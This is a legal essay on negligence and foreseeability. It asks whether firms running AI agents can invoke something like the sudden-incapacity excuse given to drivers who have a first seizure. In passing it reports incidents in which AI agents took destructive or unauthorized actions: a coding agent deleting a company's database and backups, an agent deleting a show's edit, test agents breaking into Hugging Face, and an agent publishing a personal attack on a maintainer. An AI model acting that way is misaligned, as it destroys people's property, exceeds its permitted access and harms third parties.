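# Unforeseeable first failures and what deployers of AI agents can be expected to foresee

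## Negligence, foreseeability and who runs an AI agent

Negligence is civil liability for causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, and it is one of the main ways injured people in the United States seek compensation. It does not require anyone to guard against a danger that no reasonable person would have anticipated. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, with little human direction at each step. Agents sometimes misbehave in ways that the people running them have never seen, and courts have not yet settled when those people can avoid liability because the danger was unforeseeable.

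Two cases, side by side, show the difficulty. A woman with no medical history is driving home when she has a seizure, her first, and her car hits a pedestrian. Across town, a firm that owns a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations. The agent has done the job well for eight months. One morning it moves a patient with a failing heart far down the list, for reasons the staff cannot reconstruct, and the patient dies. Nobody at the firm has seen it make a mistake of that sort. (The legal scholar Cecil Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, sketches a hospital case much like this one.)

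The driver will usually escape liability under the sudden-incapacity rule. Her excuse depends on her having had no diagnosis, no earlier blackouts and no doctor who told her to stay off the road. The jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., whom Abungu quotes, set two conditions in 1881: the person must not have expected any harm, and must have been unable to expect it even "with due care", which includes finding out whatever a careful person would have found out.

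For the firm, eight months without a failure are something like a clean medical history. But the firm chose to give the schedule to a system it knew was imperfect, and it could have had a nurse check the list each morning. Other hospitals may also already have had trouble with the same model. These facts bear on different parts of a negligence claim.

### Where courts ask what was foreseeable

A plaintiff claiming negligence has to establish that the defendant owed a duty to take care and breached it, and that the plaintiff suffered an injury. The breach must be a factual cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it, and a proximate cause, meaning that the link between the two is close enough for liability to be fair. Abungu's analysis covers only personal injury, which courts have long treated with special concern. Many of the agent incidents reported so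 far have instead caused losses of money or data, and American courts are slower to award negligence damages for purely financial loss.

Foreseeability is used in analyzing duty, breach and proximate cause, and serves a different purpose in each. The term is vague enough that one torts professor, cited in Jonathan Cardi's *Purging Foreseeability* (2005), said a foreseeable act might as well be called "strawberry shortcake".

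**Duty** is a question for the judge. An example is *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 2011. In 2004, a truck driver working for Ralphs stopped beside a freeway to eat a snack. Adelelmo Cabral veered off the road at speed, hit the trailer and died. One expert thought he had fallen asleep, and another thought he had an undiagnosed medical condition. The jury put 90 percent of the fault on Cabral and 10 percent on the truck driver. Ralphs argued that it owed no duty, and an appeal court agreed, finding such a collision too remote to foresee.

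The Supreme Court reversed. It held that duty depends on whether a whole category of careless conduct is likely enough to lead to the kind of harm that occurred. Drivers veer off freeways because they are drunk, distracted, sleepy or sick, so it is foreseeable that one will hit a parked truck. The exact spot and the reason Cabral veered did not change that. Someone who leaves an obstacle beside a busy road can therefore be expected to foresee that a driver may fall ill, even if the driver could not have foreseen it himself.

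Abungu reports that Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question, and that New Mexico and Kentucky have since followed. Their courts reasoned that judges misuse foreseeability at this stage and that a question so dependent on facts belongs to juries. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, takes the same position. Most states still consider foreseeability when deciding duty, and most of those look at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Only a handful consistently look at a general category of harm.

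The choice between a general and a specific description of the risk could decide a case about an AI agent before a jury hears it. It is easy to anticipate that a scheduling agent might put a patient in the wrong place, but not to anticipate the precise steps by which it did so. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events. As Cardi points out, duty is the only element of negligence that does not go to the jury in the first instance, so a judge who accepts the defendant's description can end the claim at that stage.

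**Breach** is the question of whether the defendant was careless, and juries normally decide it. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, sets out the Restatement's test, in which the jury weighs the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of precautions. This is a version in words of Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a defendant is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss.

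Suppose a nurse's daily check of the hospital's list costs $20 and would catch any dangerous error, and a death is valued as a $10 million loss. If a reasonable firm would estimate the chance of a fatal error at one in 100,000 per day, the expected loss is $100 a day, and skipping the check is negligent. If its estimate would be one in 10 million, the expected loss is $1 a day, and skipping the check is not negligent, even if the true chance turns out to have been far higher. "Foreseeable" means that *P* and *L* are based on what a reasonable person could have judged beforehand. Zipursky notes that a risk can be foreseeable even if it never crossed the defendant's mind, and that reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely harm is.

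The exact injury does not have to be foreseeable at this stage either. Abungu borrows an example from Cardi: two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They are equally negligent, because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

**Proximate cause** then limits which harms a careless defendant must pay for. The standard example, which Zipursky takes from the Restatement, is a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on someone's foot. The father was careless and his carelessness led to the injury, but the claim fails. Under the Restatement's test, the harm must result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Handing over the gun was careless because it might be fired, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. Zipursky adds that this test is not quite the same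 as foreseeability, since it is foreseeable that a child will drop a gun. Many courts still use the older language and ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk.

In the hospital example, suppose the firm's only lapse was a weak password that might have let an intruder steal records. If the agent misranked a patient with no intruder involved, that would fall outside the risk the password created. Cases are harder when the type of injury is expected but the way it happens is not. According to Abungu, claims sometimes fail at this stage for that reason. When an agent causes harm, it will often do so in an unexpected way.

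### Developer, deployer and user

*Acting with AI* (Yiheng Yao, 2026) compares two requests to show what agents change. Someone who asks a language model to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. Someone who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference may find the ticket already bought, because the agent can search the airlines, compare prices and enter the payment details without further human input. If something goes wrong, the user did not choose the harmful step and the developer did not specifically foresee it.

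AI systems can be agents to different degrees. Abungu uses a scale from level 0, a system that only processes what it receives, to level 4, a system that writes and runs its own code unprompted. Abungu's article covers levels 3 and 4. At level 3, a person sets the goal and the agent works out how and when to take each step. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also includes partially supervised systems, arguing that a workable liability rule has to cover both.

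*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the model developer, who trains the model, from the system deployer, who builds a product on it and connects it to tools, and the user, who starts the agent and gives it a goal. In their example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval before any purchase, and the user could have declined to give purchasing power to a system widely known to make mistakes. Shavit and colleagues observe that each party can blame the others.

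A business that uses an agent does not fit neatly into that scheme. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a software company that serves car-rental firms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the product as Cursor, a coding tool from another company. PocketOS was only a user under the white paper's definitions, but it put the agent to work on its own systems, so any question about whether it did so carefully concerns its own conduct. Herbosch's broader usage suits negligence better, since it treats a driver who chooses to rely on an autonomous car as a deployer. In that sense a deployer is whoever puts an agent to work, and a user is someone who gives it instructions within limits that a deployer has set.

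A company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI was in July 2026 when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a company has a harder time pleading ignorance than PocketOS would, because it can study the model before deploying it.

### Three senses of "first failure"

A failure may be the first of its kind for this deployer, for this model, or anywhere.

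The PocketOS deletion was, as far as public accounts show, the company's first. It took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, though the company later recovered its data. Six months later, Tom's Hardware published *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, about an agent with access to a production server. The show's makers had presumably never seen an agent do that, but anyone who had followed the PocketOS story already knew of a similar case.

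A failure is the first for a model when that model has not misbehaved that way for anyone before, although other models have. A deployer risks such a failure when it moves its agent to a new release, because the agent built its good record on the old one. Unlike one driver's seizure, which is no evidence about other drivers' health, a failure in one copy of a model is evidence about every other copy, even if instructions and tools vary from firm to firm.

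The hardest claim to establish is that a failure was the first of its kind anywhere, because that depends heavily on how the failure is described. Yao recounts a case from February 2026 in which a software maintainer rejected an agent's code contribution, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. This may well have been new for a coding agent, but software had put out damaging text about real people before. The same argument can be made about the Hugging Face break-in. News coverage at the time called it unprecedented, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describes it as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), and OpenAI says the case targets a problem that "every major AI lab" faces. That reply may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but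 it is hard to reconcile with any claim that the problem was new.

Courts excuse the driver who has her first seizure at the wheel, even though seizures are well known, because she had no warning that she might have one. A deployer asking for the same treatment therefore needs to show that nothing it knew or should have known pointed to such a failure in the agent it was running, even if other agents had already failed in the same way.

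### What the disagreement is about

One view is that a deployer who can show this should not be liable, just as the driver is not. English law may take a similar approach to some developers. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a law firm's summary of a legal statement published in July 2026, suggests that foundation model developers will mostly not be liable for uses they could not foresee, while careless users are likely to be liable for harm they could foresee. California has ruled out a cruder version of the argument. Yao explains that its statute AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy alone as a defence. A defendant can still argue that no one could have foreseen the failure.

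Another view is that a careless deployer should be liable if the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the way it happened was not. Herbosch argues for this, and Abungu would build a version of it into the duty stage for claims against developers. A third view is that foreseeability is the wrong test for agents, and that whoever runs or builds them should be liable even for failures that no care would have prevented, much as an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs.

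Which of these is most convincing depends partly on facts. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 10,000 and a firm runs it a million times, the firm can expect about a hundred failures, and the next one may not count as a surprise merely because its details are new. It also matters whether experts and pre-release tests have predicted new kinds of misbehaviour, and whether a deployer that did not train the model could have learned of those predictions in time. Another question is how much more care a deployer owes as its agents become more capable and more numerous. California's suit, filed on November 16, 2026, may bring several of these points before a court. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI's security practices were poor. That claim is about the company's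 precautions and does not require that anyone predicted what the agents would do.

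## How the law treats a first seizure at the wheel

American courts have excused drivers who black out without warning since at least the 1930s. In *Cohen v. Petty* (1933), decided by the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia, Joseph Petty was driving with his wife and two friends when he told his wife he felt sick, then fainted. The car left the road and hit a bank. One of the friends, Jeanette Cohen, sued Petty for her permanent injuries. Petty testified that he had never fainted before and had thought he was in good health, and nobody contradicted him. The court held that a driver is not negligent if an illness he had no reason to expect makes him unable to control the car, and that there was nothing for a jury to decide.

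When the Supreme Court of Ohio decided *Roman v. Estate of Gobbo* in 2003, cases from 36 states and the District of Columbia supported the same rule. The judges looked for a court that had rejected it and found none.

Under Section 11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a person's conduct during a sudden incapacitation or loss of consciousness from physical illness is negligent only if that person could reasonably have foreseen the incapacitation. The rule excuses a driver who could not reasonably have foreseen a seizure, even if the same driving would easily amount to negligence in a healthy driver. The official commentary, quoted in the Washington Court of Appeals' *Brant v. Shaw* (2025), describes such driving as "distinctly dangerous and substandard".

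### What the driver has to prove

Florida's courts set four requirements for the defence. The driver must have lost consciousness or capacity, the loss must have come before the driving that the plaintiff complains about, it must have been sudden, and the driver must not have foreseen it or had reason to foresee it.

The Florida District Court of Appeal's *Marcum v. Hayward* (2014) is a clear example of a first seizure. Jordan Marcum, an assistant manager at a pool company, was driving a company vehicle when she told the colleague beside her that she felt as if she had blacked out. She asked where they were going, then passed out. Her colleague tried to push the brake pedal with his hand, but his seatbelt held him back. They hit Angela Hayward's car, which was stopped at a red light, at most fifteen seconds after Marcum mentioned blacking out.

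Hayward argued that Marcum's "funny feeling" was an aura, a sensation that some people with epilepsy have before a seizure, and that she should have pulled over. A neurologist testified that an aura helps people who recognise it as theirs. Marcum had never had a seizure, so she had nothing to compare the feeling with. The appeal court reversed the trial judgment against her, holding that the judge should not have left the matter to the jury. Her employer was not liable either, because its liability depended entirely on hers.

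On this reasoning, an odd sign is a warning only to someone who could reasonably know what it means. A deployer that notices its agent doing something strange but harmless might make the same argument, but it would usually have had more than fifteen seconds to find out what the behavior meant.

The burden of proof makes the defence harder than it sounds. An injured person normally has to prove that the defendant was careless, but here the driver has to prove that the blackout happened and that it was unforeseeable. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, so each must be more likely than not. In *Roman* the driver had crossed the centre line, and in Ohio breaking that kind of traffic safety law is negligence in itself unless the driver proves an excuse.

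Courts differ on how much medical evidence they require. In New York, a driver who wants to end the case before trial needs "competent or expert medical evidence" on both points, according to the Appellate Division's 2022 decision in *Wozniak v. Demunda*, which involved a pharmacy employee who left the road and hit several pedestrians. Ohio courts can require less. In the Ohio Court of Appeals' *Norman v. Pearson* (2022), a diabetic driver won without calling an expert. He relied on his own account of his illness and the evidence of people who saw the crash, one of whom found him unconscious in his car.

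The law firm MWL (2013) advises that heart attacks and strokes are easy to prove, while doctors often cannot find the cause of a faint even after extensive tests. The injured person usually cannot see the driver's medical records without first filing a lawsuit. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the driver, who knows the medical history and can produce it. It would be an equally good reason to put the burden on a firm that holds the logs of what its agent did and the reports of the agent's earlier behavior.

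The defence of sudden unconsciousness often fails before the court considers foreseeability, because the driver cannot show when he lost consciousness. In *Courtright v. Youngberg*, a 1971 Washington case, the driver remembered crossing a railway line three blocks before the collision, but not the collision itself. He also had a bump on the head. The court refused to let the jury consider the defence because his evidence showed only that he did not remember the collision, and the crash could have caused the memory loss.

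In *Shoker v. McCann* (2021), the Washington Court of Appeals let a jury decide whether a driver who said he had blacked out was negligent. Robert McCann, who drove a hotel shuttle in Seattle, said that he felt blood rushing to his head just after an intersection and lost awareness immediately. But witnesses saw his vehicle wait at a red light a block further on and pull away at a normal pace when the light turned green. His passenger saw him slump only as they moved off. The vehicle then mounted the pavement and hit several people. McCann's doctors thought he had fainted for no identifiable reason, but the plaintiff's expert thought it just as plausible that he had never lost consciousness. If McCann had felt something wrong at the first intersection and driven on, he might have been careless even if he did black out later.

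Marcum's seizure had no known cause either, and she won. In her case, everyone agreed she had had a seizure, and a neurologist explained what that meant, whereas nobody could say with confidence what had happened to McCann. In the hospital example, the staff cannot reconstruct why the agent moved the patient down the list. If a court applied the drivers' burden of proof to the firm, the lack of an explanation would hurt the firm and not the patient's family, because an unexplained failure may have been one that somebody should have foreseen.

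### Which warnings count

Nino Gobbo, the 77-year-old driver in *Roman*, had had a heart bypass in 1979 and had taken medicine for chest pain since the 1980s. In March 1999 he had a heart attack at the wheel in Cleveland. His car travelled more than 1,300 feet after the first impact without braking, and four people died, including Gobbo and his wife. His doctor testified that the heart disease was stable and that there had never been a reason to tell him not to drive. The jury found that the heart attack came before the first collision and that Gobbo could not reasonably have foreseen it.

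The victims asked the court to rule that anyone who drives knowing they have a medical condition takes the risk of what it may do. The judges refused, saying that such a rule would limit the defence to people who had never had any inkling of any illness. It would also stop juries from considering whether it had been reasonable for this particular person to drive.

Knowing of a general weakness is therefore not enough in most states. The Restatement's commentary lists the relevant factors: how many episodes the person has had and how often, the circumstances in which they occurred, how far treatment can be expected to control the problem, and what the doctor advised. In *McCall v. Wilder* (1995), the Supreme Court of Tennessee added others, including whether an episode had ever happened while driving, how recent the last one was, and whether the driver had taken the medicine.

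James Ratley, the driver in *McCall*, hit Lisa McCall's car head-on. A scan after the crash revealed a brain tumour, and his estate argued that a seizure is an unavoidable emergency. But both sides agreed that he had had seizures before and knew that he had a disorder that could make him lose consciousness. The lower courts still rejected the claim. The Supreme Court reinstated it and ordered a trial, but did not find Ratley negligent. Nobody had yet established how often he had seizures or what, if anything, a doctor had told him.

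The Tennessee judges found that courts elsewhere had taken three lines on drivers with a known condition:

- Some hold the driver liable for driving at all. The judges cited older cases from Florida and Wisconsin.
- Others, such as Delaware and Iowa, leave it to a jury.
- Courts in Arizona and Texas have wanted more than a medical history before finding negligence, and often look for symptoms on the day of the accident or just before it.

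Tennessee chose to leave most cases to juries, and the Tennessee Court of Appeals was still applying its rule in 2024.

In *Brant*, a recent case, the warnings were strong enough to need a trial. James Shaw, a doctor, ran into the back of a car at a red light in Spokane in March 2022 after a stroke. He had had two transient ischaemic attacks, which are brief blockages of blood to the brain, in 2016 and 2021. One expert called them warning strokes because about a third of people who have one go on to have a full stroke. Five days before the crash, Shaw's doctor had found that he had an irregular heartbeat and prescribed a drug to prevent clots. Shaw took the first dose on the morning of the collision. His doctors had not told him to stop driving. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the appeal court reversed, partly because Shaw remembered hearing the crash, which is hard to reconcile with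 being unconscious.

*Norman v. Pearson* is hard to reconcile with *Brant*. Mark Pearson had lived with diabetes for thirty years and had had seven episodes of severely low blood sugar. During one of them, at work, his colleagues called paramedics, who measured a level in the 20s. His level after the crash was 26. About a month before the crash he had switched insulins, and he found his blood sugar low more often afterwards. Yet the Ohio judges upheld summary judgment in his favour. He had never completely lost awareness of his surroundings before, none of the earlier episodes had happened in a car, and no doctor had advised him against driving.

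The result depends on how one describes the event. It was Pearson's first total loss of awareness from low blood sugar, but at least his eighth severe attack of low blood sugar. The trial judge feared that the second description would stop every diabetic in Ohio from driving. That seems exaggerated, since a jury could have distinguished a driver with recent warnings from one whose diabetes was under control.

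Other Ohio decisions discussed in the same opinion tend to favour the injured party. In *Ciccarelli v. Miller*, the driver had been in a diabetic coma thirteen years earlier, had regularly felt dizzy for months and was not keeping to her diet. The court thought a jury might find her blackout foreseeable. In *Dunlap v. W.L. Logan Trucking*, the driver learned only after the accident that he had sleep apnoea, a disorder that disrupts breathing during sleep. He still lost, because he knew he had been nodding off at odd moments, and that gave him notice of the problem even without a diagnosis.

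In the English case *Roberts v. Ramsbottom* (1980), a man had a stroke shortly before he set out in his car, without knowing it. He hit a van, drove on, and then ran into a parked car and injured the people who sued him. The judge held him liable for two reasons. He had kept some control of the car, and so had to meet the standard of an ordinary driver. He had also kept driving after feeling strange and hitting the van, when he should have realised that he was unfit to drive.

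In *Mansfield and Another v Weetabix Limited and Another* (1997), the Court of Appeal later rejected the judge's first reason. Terence Tarleton's lorry failed to take a bend and crashed into a shop. He did not know that he had a tumour, which lowered his blood sugar and starved his brain of glucose. According to e-lawresources' student guide to the case, *Mansfield v Weetabix*, he had been in two minor incidents earlier that day. The court still excused him. It compared him with a competent driver who does not know that illness is impairing him, and said that demanding more would impose liability without fault. It also saw no reason to limit the excuse to sudden attacks.

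The earlier bumps counted against Ramsbottom, the driver who had the stroke, but not against Tarleton, because Tarleton's illness also kept him from noticing that something was wrong. A firm cannot easily use that excuse, because even if its agent is unable to detect its own errors, the people who are supposed to be watching the agent have no comparable impairment.

The drivers' rule is also narrow about what must be foreseeable. Erin Brant, the plaintiff in *Brant*, argued that the collision only had to fall within a general field of danger that Shaw should have anticipated, a phrase she took from a Washington case about a school that left pupils unsupervised near an unlocked, dark room. The judges replied that the phrase concerns duty, whereas Shaw's excuse depended on whether he could foresee "a very specific event", his own loss of consciousness. *Cabral*, the case about the truck parked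 beside the freeway, also concerned duty.

### Fault in the earlier decision to drive

An unconscious person cannot drive carefully or carelessly, so when a court holds a driver liable for a crash during a seizure, it is for something he did while still awake, usually choosing to drive. In *Roman v. Estate of Gobbo* (2001), the earlier appeal in Gobbo's case, the Ohio Court of Appeals explained that the question under Ohio law shifts from whether the driver broke a traffic law to whether he was "negligent in driving at all", given his health. Pullar, writing about the English cases in a student law journal, calls this the doctrine of prior fault.

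In a 1936 Tennessee case, a taxi driver who had been having epileptic seizures for several years had one at the wheel and injured his passenger. The court looked only at the crash and found no negligence "immediately connected with the accident". That was true, but it left out his choice to carry paying passengers despite his history of seizures. A later Tennessee court openly disagreed with the ruling, and *McCall* made the decision to drive central to the inquiry.

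The best-known statement of the idea comes from a criminal case, *People v. Decina* (1956). Emil Decina knew that he was subject to epileptic seizures. In 1955 he had one while driving in Buffalo, New York, and his car went onto the pavement and killed four schoolgirls. New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge him with causing death by criminal negligence. His crime, if he had committed one, was driving on a public road when he knew he might have a seizure. The majority distinguished him from someone who has a heart attack without warning. Decina still got a new trial because the first jury had heard confidential evidence from his doctor.

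Judge Charles Desmond dissented, listing other conditions that could make a driver lose control: diabetes, heart trouble, a knee that locks, even a tendency to sneeze. He feared that if knowing about the condition was enough for guilt, a great many ordinary people would be committing a crime whenever an accident followed. Courts in civil cases address this worry by asking how likely an attack was and what the driver had done about the risk. In *Vinci v. Heimbach*, which the Ohio appeal judges discussed in 2001, an epileptic driver had taken his medicine regularly and gone thirty years without a seizure before the one that led to the crash. The trial judge found no evidence that he had been more likely than a member of the general public to have a seizure, and dismissed the claim.

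That comparison is worth keeping in mind. Anyone at all may have a first seizure tomorrow, and no court treats this background chance as notice, because it would make all driving negligent. Notice begins when a driver has reason to think that his own chance is appreciably higher. The Tennessee judges then weigh the chance and the gravity of an accident against the usefulness of the journey and the cost of a safer alternative, much as in Learned Hand's formula. (Licensing authorities do some of this in advance, with medical limits on who may drive.)

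A driver can be at fault for decisions other than setting out. In *Green v Haynes* (2014), an English High Court case, the driver was at fault twice within a few minutes. Peter Haynes left a conference in Norwich soon after arriving, phoned his wife to ask her to make him a doctor's appointment, and started driving home. Minutes later he fainted from abdominal pain and drove into a queue of cars at a junction, leaving Simon Green with permanent brain damage. Haynes said he had felt only mild indigestion. The surgery's computer records were evidence against his account, because staff had entered a note of continuing diarrhoea and vomiting at 8.09 that morning, a few minutes after the crash.

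The judge did not believe Haynes. A man that ill, the judge held, should have realised that he might get worse and become unable to drive properly, so he should not have set off. Even if it had been reasonable to drive, Haynes should have stayed in the inside lane, at a speed that would let him stop at the roadside. Instead he was in the outside lane, driving at closer to 70 miles an hour than the 55 to 60 he claimed. Nobody had to show that he expected to faint, only that he could expect to get worse. That is a looser standard than the one the Ohio judges applied to Pearson.

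Fault can also begin in the middle of a journey. In *Kaiser v. Suburban Transportation System*, a 1965 Washington case, a bus driver passed out from a drug his doctor had prescribed. He said the doctor had not mentioned the side effect. The court held that if that was true, he was not negligent for driving after taking the drug. But he admitted feeling groggy for a few miles before the accident, and a jury could find that he should have stopped. Ten years later, another Washington driver, whose doctor had warned him that an injection might affect his driving, lost as a matter of law.

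These cases apply to AI agents more readily than the excuse itself does. Someone consciously chooses to put an agent to work, give it a password, or leave it running after a strange result. A deployer whose developer didn't disclose a known defect could compare itself to the bus driver before he felt drowsy. The comparison would no longer hold once the deployer's own staff had seen the agent going wrong.

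### Mental illness and failed brakes

The law treats sudden mental illness much less leniently. Under section 11 of the Restatement, an adult's mental disability does not count in deciding whether conduct was negligent. *Liability in negligence of the mentally ill* (Orchard, 2016) discusses an English example, *Dunnage v Randall*. A man with undiagnosed paranoid schizophrenia set himself on fire and burned his nephew, who sued. The Court of Appeal held the uncle to the standard of a reasonable person and found him negligent, whereas Petty, who also had no diagnosis, escaped liability. The New Law Journal's *Negligence* (2015) summarises the decision as holding that a medical problem is no excuse unless it entirely eliminates the person's responsibility.

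One reason is that a deluded person is still acting. A man who faints does nothing, whereas the mind of a man with schizophrenia "still directs his actions", in the words of the English judges whom Pullar quotes. In *Breunig v. American Family Insurance Company* (1970), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin gave the usual practical reasons: if one of two innocent people must suffer a loss, it should be the one who caused it; liability gives relatives who stand to inherit a motive to keep a dangerous person under control; and defendants might fake insanity. The Ohio judges in *Roman* called the fear of faking perhaps unfounded and outdated, and suggested that if the two kinds of illness deserve the same treatment, it is the harsh rule that should be doubted.

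*Breunig* softened the harsh rule, although the driver lost. Erma Veith believed that God had taken hold of her steering wheel. When she saw a truck coming, she accelerated because she thought her car would take off and she could fly like Batman. The Wisconsin court said that a sudden mental illness could excuse a driver, just as a heart attack does, if it came without warning and left her unable to control the car as an ordinary driver would. But Veith had had religious delusions before, so the jury was entitled to find that she had warning. Most American courts have not adopted even this limited exception.

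An agent that goes wrong looks more like Veith than Petty, because it keeps acting towards some end, often competently, instead of going limp. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the question is whether the deployer took care, and nothing is wrong with the deployer's mind. The failure of a car part is a closer parallel.

In *Spalding v. Waxler* (1965), an Ohio driver whose brakes had failed said that he had maintained them regularly and had no warning. The Supreme Court of Ohio refused to let him use this as an excuse for breaking a traffic safety law. The victims in *Roman* asked why a failing heart should be treated differently from failing brakes. The judges answered that mechanical failures are in theory easier to predict, and therefore to prevent, and usually result from somebody's mistake, while nobody can control a human body as precisely. They conceded that this does not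 entirely justify the distinction, and that most states excuse a brake failure that the driver could not have foreseen.

On each of these points an AI agent resembles the brake. People built it, trained it and connected it to its tools, and deployers can usually test it before relying on it. A court that followed Ohio's reasoning might therefore deny a deployer the excuse it gives to a driver who suddenly falls ill. This is less likely because Ohio is in a minority, and because its brake cases depend on statutes that set drivers' duties on the road, which have no close equivalent for most uses of agents.

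### Who should bear a loss that nobody could prevent

The judges in *Roman* said that the case set two principles against each other: only people who behave unreasonably should have to pay for accidents, and innocent people who are hurt should be compensated if possible. After a true first seizure, a court cannot follow both. Lawyers for Gobbo's estate relied on Holmes, who thought that the loss from an accident "must lie where it falls", and the majority agreed with the result. Making the estate pay would have imposed strict liability, which the majority thought out of place here, so the injured and bereaved got nothing from the estate.

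The most direct US challenge to that outcome was *Hammontree v. Jenner*, which a California appeal court decided in 1971. Jenner had a seizure while driving and crashed through the wall of a bicycle shop, hitting Maxine Hammontree. He knew he had epilepsy but had not had a seizure for about fourteen years. He took his medicine, his doctor thought he was safe to drive, and the state licensing department received regular reports on his health. Hammontree and her husband dropped their claim that he had been negligent. They argued that he should be liable anyway, as the maker of a defective product is, because he had chosen to drive with a condition he knew about.

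The shopkeepers lost, so they or their insurers bore the loss. The court reasoned that manufacturers sell goods for profit and can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, which a private motorist cannot do. It also thought that changing the rule for one group of drivers would raise questions, including how insurance should work, that only a legislature could settle properly. The decision is a strong precedent against strict liability for drivers, but a weaker one against strict liability for a company that runs an agent as part of a paid service, since such a company can add the cost of accidents to its price.

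Insurance also troubled the judges who disagreed in *Roman*. Ohio requires motorists to be able to pay for the harm they cause, and most meet this requirement by buying insurance. The victims said that a finding of no negligence prevented them from claiming on either Gobbo's insurance or their own uninsured-motorist policies, which paid only if the other driver was legally liable. Justice Paul Pfeifer accepted that Gobbo had done nothing wrong, but did not think this meant nobody should pay. He would have let the victims claim whenever a medical emergency led a driver to break a traffic law and hurt someone. In practice, an insurer would have paid, using premiums from thousands of drivers. Justice Maureen O'Connor agreed that the outcome was grossly unfair, but wanted the legislature to change the law.

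The majority regarded the insurance problem as a side issue, a matter of contracts and statutes. The appeal judges in 2001 had raised the better objection to Pfeifer's approach, which was that it would make people liable for a first heart attack even if they had no heart condition. However careful they were, they could avoid that liability only by giving up driving. Whether that is unjust depends a good deal on whether the driver or an insurer pays.

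France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, had taken the opposite view in 1964. In the *Trichard* case it held a driver liable for damage he did during an epileptic attack, without finding that he had been careless. Under the French Civil Code, the person in charge of a thing is liable for the harm it causes, unless the cause was an outside event that he could neither foresee nor prevent. The court reasoned that a seizure is not an outside event, because it comes from within the driver, so his inability to foresee it was no defence.

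Petty's passenger and the Hammontrees had to bear their own losses, but *Trichard* puts the loss on whoever controls the car, as a cost of using it. (A French statute of 1985 now governs compensation for most road accidents.) French courts also hold whoever controls a thing liable for harm caused by its hidden defects, since neither a defect nor a driver's illness counts as an outside event. If the courts treated an AI agent as such a thing, the deployer in charge of it could not use a flaw in its model as a defence, even if nobody could have found the flaw in time.

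## The case for excusing a failure no one could foresee

Holmes would have rejected the French rule. In Lecture III of *The Common Law* (1881), he argued against lawyers who believed that anyone who chooses to act must pay for whatever harm follows. One of their examples was a man who lifts a stick to defend himself and accidentally hits someone standing behind him. They said the man should bear the loss because he chose to act and the person behind him had done nothing.

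Holmes thought this reasoning had no stopping point. If a rider must pay because he spurred a horse that then bolted, he must also pay when he was riding quietly, because he chose to take the horse out. A man who has a fit in the street and strikes a passer-by would be liable for having gone there. In Holmes's view, courts require a voluntary act because people should answer only for harm they could have avoided. He wrote that "a choice which entails a concealed consequence is as to that consequence no choice," meaning that people cannot choose to avoid a harm no one can foresee.

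The same reasoning applies to the hospital whose scheduling agent moved a heart patient down the list. Suppose the hospital had tested the agent on several years of old schedules before using it, asked the developer about known faults, had a nurse check the list for the first few months, and followed reports from other hospitals. Suppose also that none of this pointed to an error like the one that killed the patient. On Holmes's view, the hospital did not choose this death by choosing to use an agent. It also did far more to look for dangers than the driver with a clean medical history, who has probably never had a brain scan.

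A firm like that may not need a special excuse. A driver needs the sudden-incapacity rule because drifting across the road would normally be negligent. The firm took reasonable care, and the patient's family would have to prove that it didn't, unless a court shifted the burden of proof to the firm because it holds the logs.

According to Holmes, someone riding quietly is not liable if the horse bolts, because that seldom happens. But an owner who takes an unruly horse into a crowded place to break it in may well be liable, even though he cannot know which way it will run. Much of the disagreement about AI agents is about whether they are more like the first horse or the second.

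### What liability would and would not deter

Another, more practical argument for the excuse is that a firm cannot take precautions against a danger it has no way of knowing about. Making it pay afterwards would not have made the patient safer, and might make firms use agents less. Holmes thought the public generally gains when people are active, and saw no sense in making them pay for accidents that no care would prevent. He considered a state fund for accident victims, but thought private insurance would do the job better and more cheaply.

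Suppose the hospital's agent fills cancelled slots faster than staff could, and so saves two patients a year who would have died waiting. It also saves the firm $600,000 a year in staff time, but it causes one unforeseeable death every ten years. If the firm must pay $10 million for each death the agent causes, it pays an average of $1 million a year and receives nothing for the patients the agent saves. The firm would save money by going back to scheduling by hand, but over ten years 19 more patients would die.

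Omri Rachum-Twaig makes a similar argument against strict liability for AI in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020). Economists usually recommend strict liability where one party is best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of preventing them. If nobody can predict what an AI system will do, nobody is better placed than anyone else, and strict liability may lead designers to do less. Yao adds that firms facing unpredictable claims may move to places with more favorable laws. Both argue from theory, and neither gives figures for how much useful activity would be lost.

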